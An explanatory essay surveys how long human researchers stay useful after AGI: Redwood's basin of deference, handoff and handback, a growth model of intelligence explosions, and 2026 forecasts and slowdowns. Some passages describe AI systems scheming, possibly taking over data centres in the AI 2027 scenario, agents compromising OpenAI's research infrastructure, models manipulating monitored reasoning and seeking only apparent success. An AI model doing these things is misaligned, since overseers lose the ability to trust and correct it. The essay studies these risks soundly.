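| Deciding how to govern the world in the long run | People | People | People |

The team's twelve members together work 480 hours a week. Before deference, they spend 300 of those hours writing code and running experiments, which leaves 180 for everything else. When AIs take over the coding and experiments, the team can spend all 480 hours on the other tasks.

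The team's decisions also affect much more research during partial deference, so an hour spent finding a mistake is worth far more than before. A poor test for honesty might have wasted a month of the team's own work before deference, but now it might waste a month of work by thousands of AIs and lead the team to trust a model it shouldn't.

Human work becomes less useful as the AIs get better at the remaining tasks. Suppose people take two weeks to answer a strategic question. An AI working at 30 times human speed could do 60 weeks of work in that time. If its own answer would be at least as good, waiting for the human one would waste those 60 weeks. Redwood Research expects human labour to become very uncompetitive soon after this point, so it recommends moving to full deference once the AIs can reliably manage what comes next.

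Under full deference, people would still make the long-run decisions about values, so AIs would not be in charge of everything forever. The AIs could ask people for advice, and part of their job would be to keep checking whether deference was going well. If people could do better, the AIs should bring them back into the work.

### The basin of good deference

The first AIs to take over alignment research don't need to be perfect if they can make their successors better. Redwood Research describes AIs as being in a "basin of good deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that their successors are more so. Clymer compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but goes over the rim if pushed hard enough.

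A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose AIs with ten serious flaws or fewer can find and fix half of them before building a successor, but add one new flaw by accident. AIs with more than ten are too flawed to find any, and also add one. If the first AIs have ten flaws, later generations have six, then four, then three. If the first AIs have twelve, later generations have thirteen, fourteen and fifteen. In this second case, people would help most by removing two flaws before the handoff. Once the AIs were improving by themselves, removing two more would matter much less.

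The AIs would also have to deal with rival projects and other outside dangers while they improved. Redwood therefore compares the extra work needed to stay in the basin with the work of making AIs more capable. The ratio might be close to zero or ten to one. At ten to one, only one month of effort in every eleven would go towards capability, so a less careful rival could easily catch up. Redwood expects the ratio to fall eventually, partly because a large supply of AI labour should benefit safety research more than capability research.

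Redwood Research guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have more than a 90 per cent chance of managing these risks if they had a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as one month. In a month, each AI running at 30 times human speed would get two and a half years of working time, and many thousands of copies might work in parallel. The AIs could gain more time by sharing safety methods with rivals or persuading governments to slow development.

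The figure is a guess, which Redwood itself marks with a question mark, and it covers only what happens after a good start. If a bad start always leads to failure, then

P(good outcome) = P(good start) × P(the AIs succeed | good start).

If the chance of a good start is 50 per cent and the AIs then succeed 90 per cent of the time, the overall chance of success is 45 per cent. Raising the chance of a good start to 60 per cent would increase this to 54 per cent, whereas raising the AIs' success rate to 95 per cent would increase it only to 47.5 per cent. If Redwood's guess is roughly right, people should put most of their effort into the start. Redwood would also use most of any lead time before the handoff and leave some for the AIs.

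People may also be hard to replace in this preparation. A developer has to test whether AIs do good work on problems with no clear answer, and Redwood Research expects those tests to depend heavily on human labour and research taste. AIs could do more of the testing if people already trusted them to judge such work, but the tests are meant to establish whether that trust is justified.

### Where the plan could fail

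Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know exactly how it works or how hard it would be to reach. It worries more that the basin could be very hard to reach. In the toy example, the limit might be one flaw instead of ten, and nobody would know where the limit was.

Redwood suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in judgement, in safety research and in how hard they try to make things go well. These experts disagree strongly about what to do, but Redwood thinks that imperfect judgement within the range of reasonable experts would mostly make the AIs less efficient, perhaps five times slower. AIs that run at 30 times human speed would then make progress at only six times human speed, so a month's lead would be worth half a year of human work instead of two and a half years.

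Redwood also suggests combining several experts' ways of reasoning. A critic replied that experts rarely do this themselves and mostly act on their own views, so AIs that imitate them might be just as reluctant to learn from people they disagree with. Redwood had already allowed for such biases and still thought expert-level judgement would probably be enough.

The period in which AIs are good enough to take over alignment research but not yet vastly superhuman could also be very short. The best human experts can learn a new subject from little information. If AIs need the same ability before anyone can safely defer to them, they could apply it to far more material than a person can study in a lifetime and might become vastly superhuman in less than a month. Redwood Research guesses that AIs won't need it, because they can make up for slower learning with more data and other strengths. It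 isn't confident about this and says deference would look much less attractive if the guess were wrong.

The 90 per cent figure also doesn't apply to scheming AIs. Redwood assumes for most of its argument that developers have dealt with scheming separately. It thinks that, for a careful developer with several months to spare, most of the remaining danger would come from undetected scheming.

Redwood warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and recommends it only when people can't get more time. It expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if they have to do it in a few months while capabilities are advancing, but much easier if they have a few years. With very little time left, Redwood thinks it could even make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming, if every alternative were worse. The estimate of over 90 per cent doesn't cover the chances of such a desperate gamble succeeding.

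AIs were not close to ready for a handoff in the spring of 2026. Redwood Research (2026) argued in April that the misalignment of current AIs would slow safety research more than other kinds of work, and would make a handoff unsafe. One problem it discussed was "apparent-success-seeking", the tendency to aim to look successful. Companies have a commercial reason to fix this where customers can easily see the failure, but less reason to fix it in conceptual research, where a bad answer may look good for years.

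A company's leaders might also ignore good advice from an AI, such as a recommendation to pause. Redwood Research imagines leaders who would rather have a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent chance of AI takeover, than a 20 per cent chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Such leaders might even train the AI to stop mentioning the danger. People who can persuade a company to follow the advice may therefore matter as much in this period as people who can improve it.

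If there is no basin, AIs could still do much of the research, but people couldn't rely on them to make each later handoff safe. Redwood mentions two alternatives, both of which it expects to be harder to achieve than deference: building computer emulations of human minds, or pausing AI development for several decades while people work on alignment. Human researchers would stay useful for decades during such a pause, as they would under MIRI's plan.

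## The view that humans stay useful long after superintelligence

Some of what people contribute to alignment may not depend on research skill, so people could stay useful even after AIs become far better researchers than they are. Seth Herd expects people to do technical alignment work for only a few years after AGI, then move on to "the more fun parts", deciding what sort of future they want and which values AI should follow in the long run. Herd told Taylor that if people do their jobs well, "our retirement will be as slow as we care to make it".

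Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of tens or hundreds of years, in a one-sentence comment on the same post, is also about this kind of work. He calls such a long period of reflection plausible but gives no reasons. One possible reason is that people may want to try a way of living for a generation before they commit to it. Another is that billions of people can't reach agreement as fast as AIs can work.

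### Advising AIs and telling them what people value

In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (August 2026), Cleo Nardo expects the people who now work on making superintelligence go well to be especially busy after a handoff. Nardo thinks it's a mistake to imagine that period as a long holiday.

Some humans would advise the AIs on subjects the AIs hadn't mastered, such as philosophy. The AIs would turn to people they trusted, so an adviser would need a good reputation among AIs as well as expertise. Advisers would also have to keep reading about what the AIs were doing and discovering, or their advice would soon be out of date. Their work on each subject would end once the AIs no longer needed help with it.

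Humans could stay useful for longer by telling AIs what people value. People often find out what they value only by reacting to something specific, such as a draft plan or a description of a possible future. Someone might like the idea of a world where nobody has to work, then read a description of an ordinary day there and object that people no longer need each other.

Nardo expects this to be difficult. The AIs have to learn people's moral judgements without asking an impossible number of questions. They then have to infer people's values from those judgements, which may be hard even with unlimited data and intelligence. They also have to find a consensus among people who disagree, which Nardo expects to be "a complete mess". Nardo is still hopeful, because the AIs would need to understand human values only well enough to get through the handoff period.

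People's values might change in the meantime. Nardo expects people to spend part of this period trying to become who they want to be, in ordinary ways such as talking to each other and reading. But an AI could influence someone's values by recommending an essay. In a conversation that Nardo invents, the AI's recommendation draws on 14 years' worth of thinking about the reader's mind. As a safeguard, it has to pick from a fixed list of ten million essays. That choice carries about 23 bits of information (log₂ of 10,000,000), whereas an essay written for the reader could contain thousands. The limit helps, but the most persuasive of ten million essays might still be very persuasive.

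### Why the AIs would ask real people

A sufficiently advanced AI might not need to ask anyone. It could simulate people, or work out their values from scans of their brains. Nardo expects the AIs to interview real people anyway, for these reasons:

1. The AIs that take over won't be aligned in every situation or at every level of capability.
2. They should therefore use "conservative means". They should stay at roughly human intelligence, keep technological growth moderate, and avoid pushing themselves or society into unfamiliar conditions.
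3. Simulating people or reading their values from brain scans would take more technology and intelligence than this allows.
4. So the AIs will have to ask.

Nardo also wants these AIs to have only minimal goals, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence, preventing coups and protecting people from extremely persuasive AI. Nardo would delay an industrial explosion or expansion into space until the AIs understand human values better.

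This argument covers AIs that deliberately stay near human level. It doesn't show that people would be useful to a superintelligence, which might well have the technology that Nardo's AIs do without. If it could predict everyone's answers, it would learn nothing by asking. People might still want it to ask, just as voters want an election even when the polls leave no doubt about the result. An election gives the winner authority and lets voters change their minds. This reason for involving people could hold however large the gap in ability, because it depends on their right to decide.

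### Handing decisions back

AIs might also return decisions to people after a handoff, which Nardo calls handback. Nardo gives four reasons why they might do so.

The AIs might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people agreed to it or because the outside dangers were smaller than people thought. A laboratory might hand its decisions to AIs because it believes a rival is two months away from building a rogue superintelligence. If the AIs discover that the rival is three years away, they could return the decisions and let people use the extra time.

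Or the AIs might achieve their minimal goals and then give back control before anyone begins the next phase.

The AIs might instead find that they couldn't finish without becoming more capable or working in less familiar conditions, and that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy if they did. Nardo adds that human decision-making might be safer for some exotic reasons. For example, a thief who steals an AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run a copy and study it in private, and it's much harder to do anything similar to a person.

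The last reason is that AIs might give up control because of misalignment. They might know that they are misaligned and be honest about that one question, or they might notice misaligned values spreading among them and hand back control before they acquire those values themselves. People probably shouldn't count on this, since giving up power would usually make an AI with bad goals less able to achieve them.

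If handback happens, human decisions might add nothing for a year and then matter a great deal. Nardo thinks handback is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions, though one commenter warned that people could lose the skill to run them. Handback also depends on the AIs choosing it. LessWrong's reference page *Handoff* (2026) lists a separate question, how easily people could reverse a handoff if they decided to. People able to do so wouldn't have to rely on the AIs to notice that the handoff was a mistake.

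### Whether this is alignment research

Taylor asked about alignment research, but much of what people would do after a handoff isn't alignment research. For example, AIs writing a specification for their successor might need to settle whether it may ever lie to protect someone's life. Ten thousand people could tell the AIs what they think about various cases, a philosopher could notice that two clauses of the draft conflict, and an elected committee could then vote on whether to adopt the draft.

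The ten thousand supply values, which is the role Taylor describes as a source of data. The philosopher does technical work by making up for a weakness in the AIs, and a red team that tested whether the successor obeyed the new clause would also be doing technical work. The committee approves a decision, which is closest to setting the research agenda on Taylor's list, since in both roles people choose a direction and leave the AIs to follow it. But approving decisions isn't specific to research, since a committee could also approve a treaty or a tax.

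Only the technical work is clearly alignment research. The ten thousand are more like patients in a drug trial, who are essential to the research but don't conduct it. Greenblatt's long reflection looks more like moral and political philosophy. It is arguably part of alignment, because an AI can't pursue what people intend until they have decided what that is.

Herd's view that technical work will last a few years is therefore consistent with Greenblatt's view that reflection could last for centuries. But the longer period gives a student little reason to become an alignment researcher, because everyone can supply values, and the AIs would want to hear from people in other jobs as much as from alignment researchers.

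### Trust too early, decisions too late

People could keep approving decisions long after their input stopped improving them. Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes trust handoff, after which AIs could seize control, from decision handoff, after which AIs make the decisions in practice, and this distinction shows how that might happen.

On a small scale, a programmer hands off decisions by giving Claude a goal and accepting whatever it suggests, unless the suggestion is obviously insane. Kokotajlo takes his large examples from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he and several colleagues published in 2025. In September 2027 of the scenario, many thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 are running in a company's data centres. They have helped set up their own network security, and they are advising the company's leaders and designing their successor. In this example of trust handoff, people still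 give the orders, but Agent-4 may well end up controlling the world if it is disloyal.

In a version of the story where things go better, decision handoff has happened by July 2028. Superintelligent AIs obey a human Oversight Committee, but the committee is in the position of the child king. The AIs negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart by themselves, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever its members objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why they were wrong, and the members eventually agreed.

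In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. Between the two handoffs, there may be a period when AIs control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, so that they could take over if they wanted to, but people still insist on approving decisions that the AIs could make better and faster. People would then face the full danger of relying on AIs and get only part of the benefit.

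Approval becomes less worthwhile as the AIs improve. In a made-up example, one AI proposal in 100 would do serious harm and a committee catches half of the harmful ones, so it prevents one serious harm in every 200 reviews. Even if the committee never blocks a good proposal, its reviews are worthwhile only if each delay does less than 1/200 as much damage as a harmful proposal would. Once only one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, the same committee prevents one harm in every 20,000 reviews, so each delay must do less than 1/20,000 as much damage.

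Companies may hand off decisions earlier than Kokotajlo expects. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes strong economic incentives to let AIs run companies, because AIs can think and decide faster than people. The change has already begun in research. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by the end of September 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People may give up business and research decisions early but keep the ones voters care about, such as those on treaties and weapons.

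### Honest AIs with different goals

Kokotajlo isn't sure it would be a mistake for humans to keep making the decisions for so long. He compares the choice to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board, scheme against its members and refuse to leave when fired. Another would always be honest and obey orders, but has different values or a different attitude to risk, and would take the organisation in a direction the board doesn't want. The board could trust the second candidate completely and still be right to hire someone else.

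The calculation about the committee assumes that people and AIs agree about what counts as harm. Suppose the AIs care slightly less about privacy than people do. Privacy could then gradually disappear even if every proposal were honest and well designed. A slow human committee could prevent that, but only if its members, unlike those in *AI 2027*, were willing to stick to their own view when a cleverer adviser disagreed.

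One of the two people who wrote Redwood Research's post on deference argued in a comment to Kokotajlo that a full handoff of decisions to AIs will go well only if the AIs don't seek power, are wise about questions whose answers nobody can easily check, and really try to answer those questions well. The commenter thought wisdom and effort might be harder to get than an absence of power-seeking. If so, people could have good reasons to keep some decisions even from AIs that don't want to take over.

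Other critics think the distinction is too vague for anyone to say when either kind of handoff happens. Onni, the commenter who raised the example of a company's employees, called both concepts "slippery". Without a clear threshold, nobody could show that a prediction of trust handoff by a certain date was wrong. Kokotajlo's ideal world might avoid trust handoff by having AIs watch each other, yet he also counts such a network as a form of trust handoff, because the AIs could all conspire. Onni worried that people would use this mild form to argue that handoff is inevitable, then treat much riskier forms as inevitable too. Onni suggested it would be clearer to ask how much oversight there is and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones.

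Decision handoff is also hard to date. Another commenter imagined a president who makes every decision personally but relies on Agent-4 for all the briefings. Kokotajlo told Onni that he was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The vagueness is a serious problem for predicting the year when humans will stop being in charge, but it matters less to the claim that late human involvement can do harm. People can examine that claim one decision at a time, by comparing what the AIs recommended with what people did and what happened next.

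### Whether people should keep the last word

The comparison with the nonprofit board assumes that people should want the future to follow their own values. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should change their values when they meet good arguments, and that they should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because they could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions and much faster. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without such a handoff would be worth less than a tenth as much as one based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise future would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible one. On these guesses, a future without the handoff would be worth less than 1 per cent as much as the best one.

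People might have something to contribute even under this plan. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to decide as a parliament would, with each moral theory getting seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would conclude that the value of a population is its total welfare, that theory would get half the seats. The AIs would have to find out what people would conclude, and might need to ask them. If there are moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to be better than people at discovering them, so human opinion would matter much less.

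People would also have to decide whether the AIs were ready. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that they aren't scheming, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks the AIs should first prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as how to run a company, and that there should be a period when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

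In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of such a future leave little room for people to determine their own lives, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. If a good future for people includes governing themselves, then a future in which AIs decide everything can't be fully good, however wisely they decide. Human involvement would then stay useful for as long as there were people, even if they made worse decisions than the AIs.

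AI companies began to argue about this openly in late 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, covers a lecture in which Ball said that much of the industry accepts AI control because of a shared intuition that it is inevitable, whether or not people think it is good.

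People may not be able to stay in charge of a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds every proposal for doing so either unstable or worse than letting AIs take charge, and knows of only one better option, which is not to build superintelligent AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI hasn't said where that limit should be or who would enforce it. If the limits held, people would stay useful partly because AI couldn't get too far ahead of them.

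## How long the interval lasts and whether it can be lengthened

The three views differ partly because their holders expect different amounts of time between human-level AI and superintelligence. MIRI thinks AI will pass human level very quickly, while Herd expects people and AIs to work together for a few years. A human researcher might finish one project in ten weeks, whereas ten years would give people time to study several generations of near-human AI and train new researchers who could still contribute.

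Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs that improve AI software would speed up or slow down as they went along.

### A simple growth model

In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The simplest model of this assumes that AIs do all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. S is the level of the software, measured by how much research the AIs can do on those chips in a month. C is the total research effort so far. In suitable units,

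dC/dt = S

S = C^r.

The first equation makes research effort proportional to the software level, so AIs that are twice as good do twice as much research each month. The second describes how software improves as research accumulates. The exponent r is the number of times S doubles when C doubles once. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, and a low r means this happens quickly.

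To double S, the AIs have to multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AIs also work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1.

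Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, and superintelligence is ten doublings away, which means that S has to grow about a thousandfold. The total time depends heavily on r:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283% | about 3,900 years | about 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 4 months | 40 months |
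| 1.2 | 89% | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 3.6 | 61% | about a day | 10 months |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the interval from just over eight years to just over two. Much more would also happen in the last months than in the first. A human reviewer who needs six weeks to understand a new system could finish before the next doubling throughout the interval if r is 1.2, but would fall several doublings behind if r is 3.6.

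The values 0.4 and 3.6 come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), where Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used them as the ends of a plausible range with a median of 1.2. They relied mainly on past trends in how much computing power an AI needs to reach a given performance. For example, if software efficiency doubled every eight months while cumulative research doubled every ten, r would be 10/8, or 1.25. Companies were also buying more chips for experiments during those years, so an estimate like this may attribute to researchers some progress that came from the chips.

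### What the model leaves out

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which need chips as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula that weights the two equally, with research output proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If the chips stay the same, doubling the labour multiplies output by only about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, the ten doublings would take almost twelve years instead of 25 months. If better software also lets AIs run the same experiments on fewer chips, the interval would fall between those two figures.

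In practice, the number of chips will grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. AI can therefore keep improving even if r is low and software progress slows. But companies need factories and power stations to add chips, so an interval that depended on hardware would probably last years.

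Nobody knows how many doublings lie between human level and superintelligence either. The number matters little if r is high. With r at 1.2, twenty doublings would take 33 months, only eight months longer than ten would. With r at 0.8, twenty would take almost 55 years.

The model also has no upper limit. If r is above 1, growth becomes infinite in a finite time, about 37 months in the example with r at 1.2. Genewein and colleagues point out that such growth normally slows into an S-shaped curve long before that. They don't know when AI research would slow. If it slowed after three doublings, AI might stay slightly superhuman for years.

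AIs improving AI is only one of four pathways to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss, and several could operate at once. Developers might give human-level AI more computing power, or find a new approach that works better than today's. Large numbers of AIs might also form an organisation more capable than any human one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that can run a thousand human-level AIs could run a million three years later. If these AIs worked together well, the company might have a superintelligence even though no single AI was smarter than a person. People could still check any one AI's work, but would struggle to follow what the organisation as a whole was doing.

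Each pathway could meet obstacles. Developers may run out of good data, although AIs can produce more by practising in simulations or the real world. Current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade, or more advanced AIs may need far more computing power. Returns may also diminish so sharply that each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, so growing effective compute tenfold a year would produce one such gain a year.

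### Current forecasts

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that AIs would make more than three years of ordinary progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts mainly on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. In its model, AIs first take over coding, then match the best human researchers in taste, and finally improve themselves without human help. During this last stage, better coding matters less and less because experiments have to wait for chips. Progress still accelerates if the AIs' taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In the model's simulations, some intelligence explosions produce superintelligence within months, while others stall until companies add more chips.

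In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimated a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. The model's figures were 26 and 43 per cent. Lifland raised them because AIs might also speed up hardware production, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer chips. These forecasts start when AIs have taken over coding, and people may still be better at choosing experiments then, so the interval after human-level AGI could be shorter.

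All such models depend on guesses. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this weakness in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* and added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

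In February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, forecast how much algorithms would improve in the first year after AIs fully automate AI research. His median estimate, given in Wiblin's *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* (2025), is that they would become 100,000 to a million times more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use, this is ten to thirteen years of progress in one. An AI company might then have the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. Greenblatt expected progress to be only about 20 times as fast as before, partly because all these researchers would need the same chips. He put the chance that progress would barely speed up at about one in four.

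More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next year.

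The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the doubling implies a much larger increase in research labour. Training compute hasn't grown faster than before, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas are also getting harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

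Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold increase in labour that only doubles the pace of progress also suggests that progress depends heavily on chips. And r can't be inferred from a single speed-up. Even with r at 0.8, AI could make research twice as fast this year, but progress would then slow down again unless companies kept adding chips.

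In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says recent evidence has led him to expect superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He used to think it was most of a decade away. AIs have become extremely good at solving well-defined mathematical problems, and Patel thinks AI research is more like solving those problems than like inventing new fields of mathematics. AI companies mainly want to know which training methods work, and an AI can find that out by trying a very large number of them.

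Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on November 27, 2026 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. This would require AIs to keep finding much better uses for a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data, and the feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence for that. His median date for full automation is 2040.

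Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. He thinks AIs are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear quickly. He and Erdil agree that a serious plan is needed even if Erdil's lower estimate is right.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in June that full superintelligence could be two to three years away. He said it could also take 10 to 20 years, which could happen if AIs stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement. But he thinks people put too much weight on this obstacle. His estimates count from the present rather than from human-level AGI, so if AGI arrives in 2028, the interval between AGI and superintelligence could be much shorter than two years.

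Irving expects alignment to change in character when models become better than the people supervising them. Today's experiments can't settle what will happen then, because today's models are still worse than people in important ways. This makes the period when models are just above human level especially valuable. A forecast of superintelligence in 2029 doesn't indicate how long that period will last.

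### AI 2027 and what happened in 2026

The best-known forecast of a short interval is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, when AI agents could do far less than they can now. In its scenario, AIs take over coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

In the scenario, human researchers stop being useful at different times. By June 2027, most of those at the leading company can no longer contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging teams of AIs. The best still help with research taste and planning, although they often learn that the AIs tested and rejected their latest idea weeks ago. In September, Agent-4 becomes better at AI research than any human. Only about six months pass between AIs taking over coding and the best human researchers becoming unnecessary for making AI more capable.

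Progress at first fell behind this schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace on quantifiable measures. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

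Forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of these forecasters now expect an AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially.

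The figures from July and November are consistent. The July figure compares many predictions with what had happened, while the November figure compares one company's research speed with the scenario. A company can be ahead of the scenario on research speed even if its models are still behind it on some skills. A single revised estimate from METR could also move the forecast back again.

*AI 2027* describes one possible future in detail, and its dates depend on the same uncertain assumptions as other forecasts, so it isn't evidence that the interval will last months. But as of November 2026, its early stages no longer look unrealistically fast, which is a reason for anyone planning a career in alignment research to take the short end of the range seriously.

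### Slowing down on purpose

Companies could choose not to build more capable AI as soon as they can, though forecasts like these usually assume they will. In the growth model, if half as much research went into improving software, every doubling would take twice as long, and 25 months would become 50. A one-year pause would instead extend the original 25 months to 37.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that Clark reprints in *Import AI 467*. It warns of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control AI. Society may need the option to gain more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

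The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists and founders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wanted people to be able to slow or stop AI development if necessary but, as The Decoder noted, did not call for a pause. They disagreed among themselves about other things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

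The AI Futures Project went further that month. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). If near-human AI existed for most of that time, someone who began training in 2027 could spend a decade working with it.

Governments have already delayed some models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a delayed release doesn't necessarily lengthen the interval, because the company may keep using the model for its own research.

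OpenAI's attempt to slow down shows why research is harder to control. On July 20, 2026, the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company then shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued, and much of the work on its new Astra models in those weeks was meant to test the safety improvements.

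On August 7 OpenAI imposed further restrictions because Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved most of these chips to other models, and the number working on those models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

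A slowdown therefore has to cover how companies use their computing power, as well as which models they train. If researchers aren't allowed to use a chip for Astra, they can use it to improve the next training method, and the delay may be much shorter than it looks. They could instead use it to study whether existing models are trustworthy, which would give alignment research more computing power as well as more time. OpenAI suggests that discussions about pacing should consider how best to use this computing power.

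OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants slowdowns to become normal. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards are in place. Auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce these standards, and developers would have to meet them before continuing to scale.

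Pachocki worries partly about monitoring. OpenAI has relied on reading the reasoning that models write down before they answer, but newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can solve more problems without it. He expects progress to depend increasingly on whether people are confident in their monitoring. If companies did wait for that confidence, the interval would last at least as long as people needed to develop better monitoring methods.

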